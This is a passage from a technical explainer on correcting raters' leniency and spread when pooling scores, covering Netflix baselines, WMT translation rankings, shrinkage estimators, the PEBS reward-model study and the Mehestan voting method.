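Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is how far the user's ratings tend to be above or below μ, and b_i is the same for the film's ratings. In Koren's example, the overall average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to be rated 0.5 stars above the average film, and Joe, a critical user, tends to rate 0.3 stars lower than the average user. The baseline prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars.

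A simple way to estimate these terms starts with the films. For each film, Koren subtracted μ from the ratings and averaged the results to get the film's term. He then subtracted μ and the film terms from each user's ratings and averaged what was left to get the user's term. In both steps, he shrank averages based on few ratings toward zero. Someone who has rated only excellent films, and rated them as other people did, gets a user term near zero, whereas mean-centering would treat that person as lenient. The method can make this distinction because it uses other people's ratings of the same films, so it isn't a local normalization.

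Netflix users differed widely in how generously they rated. Koren and Bell report in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that the user terms had a standard deviation of 0.41 stars and the film terms 0.48, so who was rating mattered almost as much as which film they rated. Rating habits also changed over time. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* notes that the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6 in early 2004, and that the ratings a user gave on a single day tended to cluster around one value.

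The contest measured error by squaring each miss, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so large misses counted more. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of about 1.05 stars. The baseline with user and film terms reduced it to 0.980, and letting those terms vary over time reduced it to 0.961. Koren then multiplied the film term by a spread for each user, much as the measurement model does, and the error fell to 0.956. Netflix's existing system scored 0.951. Most of the improvement therefore came from offsets. Adding spread helped only a little, which is consistent with the MovieLens tests, where z-scores improved little on mean-centering.

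Later recommender models mostly learn rating habits and tastes together instead of rescaling the ratings first. Koren and Bell describe a model that adds to the baseline a term for how well a film's characteristics match a user's tastes, then fits all the terms at once. Once a model is good enough, normalizing the ratings seems to make little difference. *A Comprehensive Review on Non-Neural Networks Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems* (2021) tested this on a million MovieLens ratings. Normalization cut a basic model's average error from 1.482 stars to 0.825, but a stronger model's only from 0.760 to 0.758. The basic model's original error is far worse than the 0.835 that Herlocker and colleagues got on a smaller MovieLens sample by just averaging each film's ratings, so normalization was probably making up for a poor fit.

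Recommender systems can also learn from implicit feedback, such as what people buy or browse. These records have no rating scale to correct, though they still depend on which items people had a chance to see.

### Translators who find more errors

Evaluating machine translation is closer to pooling communities' feedback, because researchers combine many people's scores to rank systems. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in translations from English into German and Chinese. A formula converted the errors into penalty points, with more points for major errors than for minor ones. Some translators gave far more points than others for the same translations. From reading the data, the researchers suspected that this was mostly because some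 translators were harsher and called an error major when others called it minor.

Three translators had scored every translation, so Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings. They then compared the studies in pairs, using a strict test. A pair counted as stable only if every statistically significant difference between systems in one study pointed in the same direction in the other.

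They compared four treatments of the translators' scores. The first left the scores unchanged, and the second converted each translator's scores to z-scores. The third multiplied each translator's scores by a constant so that all the translators had the same average. The fourth also equalized the averages, but then gave more weight to translators who found more errors. This weighting was based on the theory that experts rarely mark false errors but miss different numbers of real ones. If so, a harsh rater may be a careful one, and correcting for harshness would discard useful information.

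Z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but the improvement was often small in a well-designed study, where translators have equal workloads and the same person scores every system's version of a given document. With this grouping, a harsh translator penalizes all the systems alike. In the German data, it roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations at random.

Z-scores helped much more when the design was poor. If the translations were not grouped, one system could get a harsh translator more often than its rivals, and z-scores removed much of the resulting distortion. Equalizing the averages helped almost as much, but giving more weight to translators who found more errors did little. Z-scores also clearly helped when a few translators did most of the rating, though in the German data they did not make these lopsided studies as stable as balanced ones. In the Chinese data,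 the lopsided studies were more stable to begin with, which the researchers attribute to those translators, who happened to agree about the systems overall but not about individual documents.

Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only "weakly", since the largest gains came in studies that didn't follow their other advice. They also warn that reducing the variance of a ranking could bias it away from the true one. Their test cannot detect this bias, because a method that makes the same mistake every time will score perfectly on stability. Their raters were trained professionals following detailed guidelines, so the results may not carry over to a forum's voters, who have no shared instructions.

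### How one system's score changes another's rank

A bias of this kind had already appeared at WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Annotators there scored translations from 0 to 100, and the organizers converted the scores to z-scores before averaging them for each system. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, pointed out that a translation's z-score depends on what else was in the annotator's batch. In her example, a translation gets a raw score of 50 in three different batches:

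| Scores in the batch | Z-score of a 50 |
|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | +0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1.) If the annotators have different habits, the adjustment is right. But the second batch might contain a translation deliberately damaged to check that the annotator was paying attention, and the third might contain an excellent human translation. The adjustment would then raise one system's score because it appeared beside a terrible translation and lower another's because it appeared beside an excellent one.

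Knowles tested how often this affected the rankings from 2018 to 2020 by removing the human translations, recalculating the z-scores, and checking whether the remaining systems changed order. The results depended on how the organizers had built the batches. When annotators scored isolated sentences, almost every batch included every system, and the order changed in 4 of 21 language pairs. When they read whole documents in order, still scoring each sentence separately, batches were often too short to include every system, and the order changed in 18 of 25. Removing the best system changed the order of the others in none of the 21 rankings from isolated sentences and in 17 of the 25 from whole documents.

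Standardization lets one system affect another's score. Removing a system cannot change the others' raw averages, so a ranking based on raw scores would have kept the rest in the same order. With z-scores, removing an excellent system lowers the average of every batch it was in, which raises the scores of the other systems in those batches. The remaining systems would all benefit about equally if they shared those batches equally, but when the batches contained whole documents, some benefited more than others.

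Many of the changes were small, such as two closely matched systems trading places, but some were larger. For English to German in 2020, Knowles made the human translations look worse by dividing their scores by various amounts. Dividing by 1.5 put a system called AFRL significantly ahead of one called PROMT_NMT, and dividing by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead, even though neither system's raw scores had changed.

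Raw scores would have avoided this problem, but each system's score would then have depended partly on whether it got a lenient or harsh annotator. Knowles suggests having every annotator score the same calibration set, whose items would serve as anchors, or at least giving annotators comparable mixes of systems and documents.

### Raters who saw better items

The problem at WMT is an example of a general flaw in local normalization, which treats people who rated better items as lenient. Suppose two forums have the same standards and use the scale the same way. On one, moderators delete weak answers before anyone rates them, and the three remaining answers get 3, 4 and 5 stars. The other publishes everything, and its three answers get 1, 2 and 3.

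Mean-centering turns both sets into −1, 0 and +1. The moderated forum's 3-star answer scores −1, while an equally good answer in the open forum scores +1. The open forum's 2-star answer also scores higher than the moderated forum's 3-star answer, at 0. Z-scores, min-max scaling and ranks all misorder the answers in the same way.

These are the same ranges as in the GroupLens example, where one reader gave scores from 3 to 5 and the other from 1 to 3. The correction was right for those readers because they had rated the same articles, but it is wrong for the forums because they rated different answers. The scores are identical in both cases, and provably no local normalization can distinguish the two.

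People's choices about what to rate can cause a subtler version of the problem. Koren corrected each film's term for the number of films the user had rated that day, which cut the baseline's error from 0.956 to 0.928, a much larger gain than the one from spread. He suspected that people who rate many films at once are mostly recalling films they watched long ago. Those who loved a popular film remember it and rate it highly, while those who disliked it have forgotten it and don't rate it. With a notoriously bad film, the people who hated it are the ones who remember and rate it.

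Koren had not confirmed his explanation, but if he is right, a film's average from such sessions reflects the people who loved or hated it rather than its whole audience. Estimating user and film terms together doesn't solve this, because the missing ratings would have differed from the ones people gave. Koren considered the pattern to be noise that a recommender should filter out.

### Groups that hardly care

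Dividing by the standard deviation also fails when a community has almost no preference among the items. Suppose two forums, each with 200 readers, rate answers A, B and C. In the first forum, the approval rates are 10, 20 and 30 percent, so its members clearly prefer C. In the second, each reader has the same 20 percent chance of upvoting each answer, but by chance A gets 42 upvotes, B 40 and C 38, which makes the rates 21, 20 and 19 percent.

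| Answer | Forum with a preference | Indifferent forum | Sum of rates | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 21% | 31 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 40 | 0 |
| C | 30% | 19% | 49 | 0 |

Adding the rates makes C the clear winner. Z-scores produce a three-way tie because the first forum's scores are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 and the second's are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so a few accidental votes cancel a strong preference. Min-max scaling and ranks also produce a tie.

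In the measurement model, the variance of a community's ratings is approximately b_c² times the variance of its valuations, plus the variance of the noise. When the valuations hardly vary, the standard deviation comes almost entirely from noise, and dividing by it magnifies the noise until it looks as large as another community's real opinions. Reinforcement learning methods that standardize scores separately for each prompt can also magnify noise this way when all the responses are about equally good.

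A single rater who gives 99 items a 70 and one item a 71 can produce an even more extreme result. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.1, so the 71 gets a z-score of nearly 10. If the last item had also received a 70, the standard deviation would be zero and the z-score would be undefined. WMT's organizers discarded annotators whose scores never varied, but under that rule they would have kept the rater who gave a single 71.

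One safeguard is to compare the spread of a community's approval rates with the spread chance would produce. With 200 readers and a 20 percent approval rate, chance gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. The indifferent forum's rates have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so they contain no evidence of a preference, and an analyst should not rescale them to widen their spread.

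The two forums in the original example pass this test easily. Chance explains about 3 points of the small forum's standard deviation of 10.3, and about a quarter of a point of the large forum's 2.4. But the test cannot show why the large forum's rates are closer together. Its members may feel just as strongly but rarely upvote, in which case it is correct to stretch their scores with z-scores. Or they may care less which answer wins. Z-scores would then exaggerate their opinions, which is justified only if there is an ethical reason to give every community an equal say regardless of how much it cares.

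## Estimating a community's habits from few ratings

Correcting for a community's rating habit requires an estimate of that habit, and an estimate from only a few ratings can add more error than it removes. Suppose that on a 0–100 scale, a forum's mean rating is typically 10 points above or below the average forum's, a difference called its offset. Single ratings typically differ from their forum's mean by 20 points, because items vary in quality and readers disagree. Ignoring the offset then typically leaves an error of 10 points, while estimating it from a single rating leaves an error of 20. Averaging n ratings divides the 20-point error by √n, so four ratings reduce it to 10 points, and the correction improves on ignoring the offset only with five or more.

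Conference organizers who want to correct for reviewers' leniency have only a few scores from each reviewer. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." Langford's explanation was that the papers a reviewer received varied in quality much more than reviewers varied in leniency, so a low average was better evidence of weak papers than of a harsh reviewer.

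Another machine learning conference, NIPS, did adjust its scores, but cautiously. According to *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), John Platt built the first model in 2002 using regularized least squares, which keeps corrections small unless the data strongly support larger ones. The area chairs, who help decide which papers to accept, used the corrected scores alongside the originals.

Even one rating per reviewer carries a little information. Wang and Shah considered two papers and two reviewers, with each reviewer randomly assigned one paper. They assumed only that a reviewer would score a better paper higher than a worse one. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.2. The better paper leads by 0.7 if the lenient reviewer gets it and trails by 0.4 if the strict reviewer does. Because the gap is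 larger when the better paper has the higher score, Wang and Shah pick the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises with the gap. One version of their rule picks the better paper 53 percent of the time in this example. They proved that such a rule always beats a coin toss, whatever the reviewers' habits, and that no rule without randomness can guarantee this. But a gain of three percentage points is small, and doing much better requires some knowledge of how raters usually behave.

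### Fixed and random effects

Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies, provides that knowledge by estimating how much groups differ in general. Medical researchers pool trials that vary in size and may vary in true effect, much as an analyst pools forums that vary in size and may vary in offset. Each trial's result has a sampling variance, V, which measures how much the result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. For an average of n independent ratings, V is the variance of a single rating divided by n.

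A researcher who uses a fixed-effect model assumes that all the trials have the same true effect and differ only by chance. In a random-effects model, the true effects themselves differ, with a between-group variance called τ² (tau squared). The usual weights are:

fixed-effect weight = 1 / V

random-effects weight = 1 / (V + τ²)

Suppose one forum gives an answer 100 ratings and another gives it 4, and single ratings have a variance of 400. The sampling variances of the two averages are then 4 and 100, so with fixed-effect weights the larger forum counts 25 times as much. If the forums' true averages also differ, with a between-forum variance (τ²) of 100, the weights become 1/104 and 1/200, and the larger forum counts only 1.9 times as much. Its extra ratings make its own average more precise but provide little information about opinions in other forums. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026),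 in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, warn that this shift of weight toward small studies worsens the effect of bias when those studies are biased in the same direction. An analyst may also have ethical reasons to choose weights that don't maximize precision.

An analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the groups' estimated offsets, because noise makes the estimates more spread out than the true offsets. If the estimates have a variance of 150 and the average V is 50, τ² is about 100. If the result is negative, the analyst sets τ² to zero. Deeks and colleagues note that the estimate is poor when there are only a few groups, so an analyst with data from three forums can learn little about how much forums differ in general.

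The size of τ² also matters for interpreting a pooled average. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares eight real trials, whose results agreed closely, with 80 invented studies, whose results varied widely. The two sets had the same average and standard error. Reporting only those two numbers for a group of forums could likewise hide disagreement among them.

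### Shrinking an offset toward the average

The same two variances determine how far to trust a single group's own estimate. Shrinkage combines it with the average of all the groups:

shrunk offset = ω × group's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average of all groups

A weight ω of 1 makes the full correction, and a weight of 0 treats the group as average. Noise in the group's own estimate adds ω²V to the expected squared error. Pulling the estimate toward the average also removes part of any real difference, which adds (1 − ω)²τ². The total is:

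expected squared error = ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives ωV = (1 − ω)τ², and therefore:

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

If a forum averages 20 points above the rest, and τ² is 100 and single ratings have a variance of 400 as before, the correction depends on the number of ratings as follows:

| Ratings | V | ω | Shrunk offset | Typical error, full correction | Typical error, shrunk |
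|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.83 | 16.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.96 | 19.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With no correction the typical error is 10 points, so shrinkage is more accurate than both alternatives at every sample size. By 100 ratings, though, it hardly differs from the full correction. These errors are averages over many forums, and a forum that really is 20 points more lenient than the rest does worse under shrinkage than under the full correction when it has few ratings, because shrinkage treats half or more of its offset as chance.

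The formula accounts only for random error. If a forum scores high because it saw better items, more ratings push ω toward 1, and the analyst subtracts nearly all of an offset that isn't a rating habit. When votes are influenced by earlier votes, a hundred of them contain less information than a hundred independent ones, so the calculated V is too small and the method shrinks the estimated offset too little.

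Shrinking toward a common average also assumes that nobody could have predicted which groups would score high, an assumption Higgins and colleagues call exchangeability. If an analyst has good reason to expect one kind of forum to be lenient, it makes more sense to shrink each forum toward the average for its kind. One version of *BA-DPO* (2026), a method for training language models on preference pairs from biased annotators, has this structure. It estimates an annotator's bias as the sum of a shared mean, an offset for the annotator's class, and an individual deviation.

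### PEBS and the PRISM raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to individual people's ratings of chatbot replies in PRISM, the slider dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected. The method has three steps. Raj first trained one reward model on preference pairs from everyone together, so that each reply got a single score, r, regardless of who was judging. The second step was to fit a straight line for each rater:

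rating = offset + slope × r + noise

This is the measurement model from earlier, except that the reward model's score replaces the rater's valuation and the slope replaces the spread. It improves on mean-centering because a rater who happened to see good replies won't look lenient, provided the reward model scores good replies higher. In the third step, Raj shrank each rater's offset and slope toward the averages for all raters, using separate values of τ² and V for the offset and the slope.

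For PRISM offsets, τ² was 115.7, so raters typically differed from the average by about 11 points. The variance around the common line was about 552, which means an offset gets half its weight from the rater's own data after about five ratings. Slopes are harder to estimate because their sampling variance also depends on the replies:

V of slope = noise variance / (n × variance of r among the rater's replies)

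If the reward model gave all of someone's replies similar scores, those ratings provide almost no information about the slope. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the same problem with language models that grade answers in place of people. With five human-scored examples for a grading rubric, the slope is "essentially unconstrained", and the method uses information from other rubrics to estimate it.

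Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 people, who had each given between 6 and 144 ratings, by predicting ratings withheld from the fit. With one common line, the root-mean-square error was 25.52 points. Using a separate line for each person reduced it to 23.73, and shrinking those lines reduced it to 23.33. Most of the improvement came from treating raters individually, and shrinkage accounted for the last 0.4 points. An error of 23 points on a 100-point scale leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

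Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for offsets and slopes together. Correcting offsets still helped when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores at random, so the benefit came from knowing only how high a person tends to rate. This fits the Netflix results, where spread added little once the model included offsets. On a harder test that withheld whole conversations, the gain from PEBS fell to 5.9 percent, while P-GenRM, a rival method that sorts users into types learned from their behaviour, achieved 8.1 percent.

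The number of ratings per person mattered about as much as the theory suggests. Separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the common line. Shrunken lines did better than the common line from five ratings onward, but worse at around three. This may be because the formula is guaranteed to improve estimates only when τ² and V are known, and PEBS has to estimate them. Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given five ratings.

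### Why pair accuracy stayed the same

The model ordered 68.34% of preference pairs correctly with both the common line and shrinkage. The accuracy is the same because each pair comes from one rater, so both scores go through the same line, and a line with a positive slope can't change their order, whatever its offset. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't change the measured accuracy.

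PEBS can change how confident the model is about each pair. The average log loss, which reward-model training minimizes, fell by 5.7 percent, although the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the drop to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. This explanation is puzzling because offsets cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula, so only the slopes could have changed the loss.

Correcting offsets does nothing for a developer who trains only on pairs from the same rater. It matters when someone adds or averages scores across raters, or compares lenient raters' scores for one answer with harsh raters' scores for another.

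### Where PEBS helped and where it made things worse

PEBS reduced the error by 9.7 percent on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated harmfulness on a 0–100 scale. Predictions on this dataset improved only when Raj corrected both the offsets and the slopes, and correcting either alone made them worse. On OpenAssistant messages grouped by author, PEBS reduced the error by 1.2 percent.

Raj also treated 18 subreddits in the Stanford dataset as the raters, which is the closest of these tests to pooling communities. The error fell by 8 percent, but shrinkage contributed nothing, because each subreddit had so much data that ω was practically 1. Large forums need a correction for their habits but not shrinkage, which is useful for individuals, small forums and new ones.

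A formula based on τ², the noise and the number of ratings predicted the gains on PRISM, PluriHarms, OpenAssistant and the subreddits to within 0.2 percentage points. (The OpenAssistant prediction used a different test from the one that gave 1.2 percent.) On MultiPref, where annotators compare answers on a five-point scale, the formula predicted an 18 percent gain, but the actual gain was 0.5 percent. Raj attributes this error to the assumption that habits and noise follow normal distributions, which a five-point scale violates.

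The worst results came from HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators. Raj used its five scoring attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as stand-ins for raters, and trained reward models from different base language models to predict coherence. PEBS cut the coherence error by 42 percent with Phi-3-medium, but raised it by 171 percent with Llama-3-8B and by 110 percent with Yi-1.5-34B. The result with Mistral-Small was unclear. The error also rose by about 60 percent for each of two other models, which had a different architecture and a narrower form of training.

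The Llama and Yi models had given nearly all the answers similar coherence scores. That would make the slopes very hard to estimate, though Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause of the failures. When Raj trained the four main models on verbosity instead, PEBS improved the coherence predictions but made the verbosity predictions worse for all four models. These failures show that PEBS can make predictions much worse when the reward model's scores barely vary. A developer can check for this beforehand. The failures involved attributes rather than human raters, so they don't show that PEBS would misjudge people nearly as badly.

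Even on PRISM, the method's predictions were worse than the common line's for 28 percent of raters. The method shrinks estimates most for people with few ratings, so if those people come mostly from underrepresented groups, it makes the groups look more typical than they are. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters separately when unusual views matter to the decision.

### Demographic groups as a shortcut

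Raj tested whether raters' age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained their fitted offsets and slopes. Such a link would make it easier to estimate a new rater's habits. After a correction for multiple tests, only gender's effect on offsets remained, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variation.

Some published demographic differences may also be less certain than they look. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalyses POPQUORN, a dataset of text ratings with information about the annotators. Its first model allowed for differences between items but not between individual annotators, so it treated many ratings from the same few people as if each came from a different person. In that model, non-binary annotators scored 0.235 points lower, with a standard error of 0.060, a highly significant difference. Adding an offset for each annotator barely changed the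 estimate, to 0.229, but raised the standard error to 0.215, and the difference was no longer significant.

Demographic groups don't count as communities here, because their members may not share any norms about rating. The half-star gaps between Google Maps and Yelp are much harder to dismiss. But to judge whether a forum is lenient, an analyst should count its raters as well as its ratings, since 500 ratings from five people are weak evidence about the forum's other members.

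### The dispute over standardized effects

Shrinking the offset doesn't address the other step in computing a z-score, dividing by the standard deviation. When studies use different scales, meta-analysts similarly divide each study's difference between two groups by the standard deviation of its scores, then pool the resulting standardized effect sizes. Critics have objected to this practice for decades, and *Change of d-irection*, a February 2026 critique of psychological meta-analysis, continues the argument.

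Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, gives an example from experiments on negative priming, in which people respond more slowly to something they have just ignored. The effect was 86 milliseconds in older adults and 53 in younger ones. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gave 0.58 for older adults and 0.83 for younger ones, reversing the order because older adults' reaction times varied more. Baguley prefers to report differences in their original units, and points out that unreliable measurement and an unusually narrow or wide sample also distort standardized effects.

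Defenders of standardization reply that the original units are often unhelpful. An article in The Psychologist argues that many psychological measures are specific to one study's materials, so readers need standardized effects to compare them. Baguley accepts standardization in some such cases. Deeks and colleagues say it works only if the standard deviations differ solely because the scales differ, not because some populations are more varied or some measurements less reliable. *Under my umbrella* shows algebraically that when the raw difference is the same in every study, all the variation in the standardized effects comes from the standard deviations.

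Z-scored feedback depends on the same condition. Suppose two forums both rate sourced answers 10 points above unsourced ones, but the ratings have a standard deviation of 10 in the first forum and 20 in the second. Z-scoring turns the gap into 1.0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so the first forum seems to care twice as much about sources and has twice the influence on a pooled score. That would be right if the second forum used a wider range of scores to express the same opinions, since 10 points would then mean less there, but wrong if it rated a wider mix of answers or its members disagreed more with one another.

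A standard deviation estimated from few ratings is unreliable. For roughly normal ratings, it is typically off by about a third with five ratings and about a tenth with 50. *Simultaneous synthesis of treatment effects and mapping to a common scale* points out that dividing by such an estimate makes studies' results vary more. An analyst can shrink the estimate toward the average spread, as PEBS does with slopes. Another option is to use one standard deviation for each scale instead of one for each study. *Synthesis of depression outcomes reported on different scales* compares this option with the usual method. For forums that all use the same five-star scale, it would divide every forum's ratings by the same number, which is more stable but leaves any real differences in spread uncorrected.

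Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Standardized Mean Differences*, propose recalculating the effects with the same relative variability assumed for every study, to see how much the conclusions depend on each study's own standard deviation. An analyst can do the equivalent for feedback by ranking the answers twice, once with each forum's own standard deviation and once with a common one. If the top answer changes, the right ranking depends on why the forums' spreads differ, and the analyst needs evidence about that before trusting either ranking.

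## Using shared items to put communities on one scale

When two communities rate different items, a gap between their averages can come from the items or from their rating habits. In the measurement model, if both communities have the same spread, b, the gap is:

ȳ_1 − ȳ_2 = (a_1 − a_2) + b·(v̄_1 − v̄_2) + noise

This is one equation with two unknowns, the difference in offset and the difference in average valuation. More ratings reduce the noise but don't separate the two unknowns, which statisticians call an identification problem. The moderated forum that averaged 4 stars and the open forum that averaged 2 could differ by two stars in leniency, two stars in the quality of their answers, or one star in each.

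Items that both communities have rated supply the missing equation. If the communities value such an item equally, the valuations cancel, and the difference between their two scores is a_1 − a_2 plus noise. For example, if both forums give the same answer 3 stars, they are equally lenient, and the moderated forum's other answers really are better. If the moderated forum gives it 4 and the open one gives it 2, the whole gap comes from rating habits. Apart from noise, two shared items of different quality are enough to estimate the spread as well. Comparing scores for the same items also avoids the problem Langford saw at ICML, where papers varied much more than reviewers did.

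People who rate in both communities can provide a similar link. If they score the two forums' answers about equally, the answers are probably about equally good, so a gap between the forums' averages would come from different rating habits. This works only if these people rate the same way in both places, but they may well pick up each forum's customs.

An analyst can put two communities on one scale even if they have no items or raters in common. If A shares items with B, and B with C, the analyst can convert A's scores to B's scale and then to C's, though the errors of the two conversions add up. But if no chain of shared items or raters connects two groups of communities, their ratings contain no evidence about how the groups' scales relate.

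### From school tests to star ratings

Examiners have the same problem when they write a new test each year. If this year's pupils get lower marks, the test may be harder or the pupils may be weaker, so examiners repeat some questions from the old test. In mean-and-spread linking, they estimate how difficult each repeated question was for each year's pupils. They then find the shift and stretch that give both sets of estimates the same mean and standard deviation, and apply that conversion to the rest of the test.

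The equivalent formula for ratings converts a score from community A to community B's scale:

converted score = M_B + (S_B / S_A) × (score − M_A)

M and S are the mean and standard deviation of each community's scores for the shared items only. Linking therefore preserves differences in quality between the communities' items, which a z-score erases because it uses all of a community's items.

The restaurants that Li and Hecht matched on Google Maps and Yelp can serve as anchor items. They averaged 4.2 stars on Google with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 3.5 on Yelp with a standard deviation of 0.7. A restaurant with 4.4 stars that appears only on Google therefore converts to 3.5 + (0.7 / 0.4) × 0.2 = 3.85 stars on Yelp's scale, which preserves its relative position. The best prediction of how Yelp users would rate it is slightly closer to Yelp's average, at about 3.76, because the correlation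 between the platforms was only 0.74.

The anchor items need to cover the whole range of quality. Raval found that Google's ratings exceed Yelp's by more for bad businesses than for good ones, so an analyst who used only good businesses as anchors would correct the bad ones by too little. Noise from having too few ratings per item also inflates the estimated spread. If it doubles the variance of community A's scores on the shared items, S_A is 41 percent too large, and the formula shrinks the gaps between A's items to 71 percent of their proper size.

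### Why local normalization fails even with shared items

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) studied how to combine scores when each voter has rated only a few of many items. Their modest requirement is that if all the voters agree about the items and their scores differ only in offset and spread, a voting rule should recover their common valuations, up to a shift and a stretch, once enough people have scored each item. This requirement applies only if every pair of voters has scored at least two of the same items, and each voter in the pair gave those two items different scores.

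Their illustration has four items with true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score the first three items, and their scores are 1 below the true values. The other half score the last three, doubling the true values and adding 2. The last two columns below compare min-max scaling with Mehestan, the method that Allouah and colleagues propose:

| Item | True value | First group | Second group | Average after min-max | Mehestan |
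|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −3 | not scored | 0 | −0.17 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| D | 2 | not scored | 6 | 1 | 1.17 |

Min-max scaling gets the order right, but it makes the gap between B and C four times as large as the gap between A and B, when it should be twice as large. With z-scores, the ratio is six. More voters of the same two kinds wouldn't change either result.

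Allouah and colleagues use a harder case to prove that local normalization fails in general. Each item's true value equals its number, and each voter scores items 1 and 2 and one other. Min-max scaling turns the scores of someone who rated items 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.5 and 1. For someone who rated items 1, 2 and 100, the scores become 0, about 0.01 and 1. Items 3 through 100 therefore all tie with a score of 1.

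The theorem covers any normalization that uses only a voter's own scores, preserves their relative gaps, gives the same result however the voter shifts or stretches the scale, treats all items alike, and doesn't jump when a score changes slightly. Z-scores and min-max scaling both meet these conditions. If an analyst then combines the normalized scores for each item separately, such as by mean or median, the correlation between the results and the true values falls toward zero as the numbers of items and voters grow. The theorem doesn't cover ranks, which don't preserve relative gaps, but they fail here in the same way because everyone's third item gets the top rank.

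These voters are all honest and agree with one another. They have also all rated items 1 and 2, which is enough to solve the problem. If a voter's scores for those two items are only 1 percent of the range apart, that voter must also have rated something far from them. A local normalization can't use this information because it never compares one voter with another.

### Mehestan's four steps

Mehestan first applies min-max scaling, which produces a score x_na for each item a that voter n rated. The next two steps correct each voter's scores by comparing them with other voters' scores, and the last step combines the results.

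The second step finds a common spread. For each pair of items that voters n and m both scored, with different scores for the two items, Mehestan compares the gaps:

s_nm = average of |x_ma − x_mb| / |x_na − x_nb|

s_n = 1 + robust mean of (s_nm − 1) over all comparable voters m

Each s_nm is an estimate, based on voter m, of how much to stretch voter n's scores. In the hard case, the gap between items 1 and 2 is 0.5 for the first voter and about 0.01 for the second. Mehestan therefore stretches the second voter's scores 49.5 times as much as the first voter's, which puts items 3 and 100 the right distance apart.

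The third step finds a common offset from the items that both voters scored:

τ_nm = average of (s_m·x_ma − s_n·x_na)

τ_n = robust mean of τ_nm over all voters m who share an item with n

In the four-item example, both groups have the same gap between B and C after min-max scaling, so neither group's scores need stretching relative to the other's. But the first group scores B and C at 0.33 and 1, while the second scores them at 0 and 0.67. Mehestan subtracts 1/6 from the first group's scores and adds 1/6 to the second's, which makes the groups agree on both items.

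The last step combines the adjusted scores for each item:

final score of item a = robust median of (s_n·x_na + τ_n)

The robust median is the number z that minimizes z²/2λ + Σ|z − adjusted score|. The first term pulls the result toward zero, so an item with few votes stays near zero, and λ limits how far one voter can move the result. The robust mean limits extreme values before averaging, but relaxes the limit as more people vote, so with enough voters it equals an ordinary mean. Allouah and colleagues choose these limits so that removing any one voter changes an item's final score by at most L, which the operator sets.

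This protection matters because comparing voters with one another lets a malicious voter try to shrink an opponent's scale until the opponent seems indifferent. Methods that rely on a chosen set of reference items usually lack this protection, since changing the set can make everyone's scores change sharply.

The guarantee of recovering the true values requires many voters for each item:

voters needed per item = (8 / L) × (largest gap between true values / smallest gap)²

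In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so 1,280 voters per item are enough for the guarantee to hold when L = 0.1. Mehestan can work with fewer.

### Results with 150 simulated voters

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 items. The honest voters all had the same underlying valuations, but their scores had random offsets and spreads. Each scored a random selection of items, except that half the voters never scored the best fifth and the other half never scored the worst fifth. The researchers measured the correlation between each method's results and the true values, and averaged it over 20 runs.

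The median of the raw scores did badly throughout. When voters rated enough items, Mehestan recovered the true values, while min-max scaling followed by a median did not. But Mehestan did worse than that method when voters rated very few items, which the researchers attribute to a lack of comparable voters. If each voter scores 10 percent of the items available to them, two voters share about two items on average, just enough to compare their spreads. At 2 percent, fewer than one pair of voters in ten would share any.

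Setting L to 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy when everyone was honest, but improved it a good deal when malicious voters scored every item at random. Mehestan's advantage was also larger when a few items had extreme values, because min-max scaling squeezes the other items' scores together.

The honest voters in these simulations agreed perfectly and made no random errors, which favours Mehestan. The results therefore don't show how well it would combine communities that want different things.

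Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare online videos to build public recommendations, adopted a modified version of Mehestan. The platform first turns each contributor's comparisons into scores, then puts the scores on one scale and combines them. The published account of this design dates from 2022, and the live platform may have changed since.

### One calibration set for 14 languages

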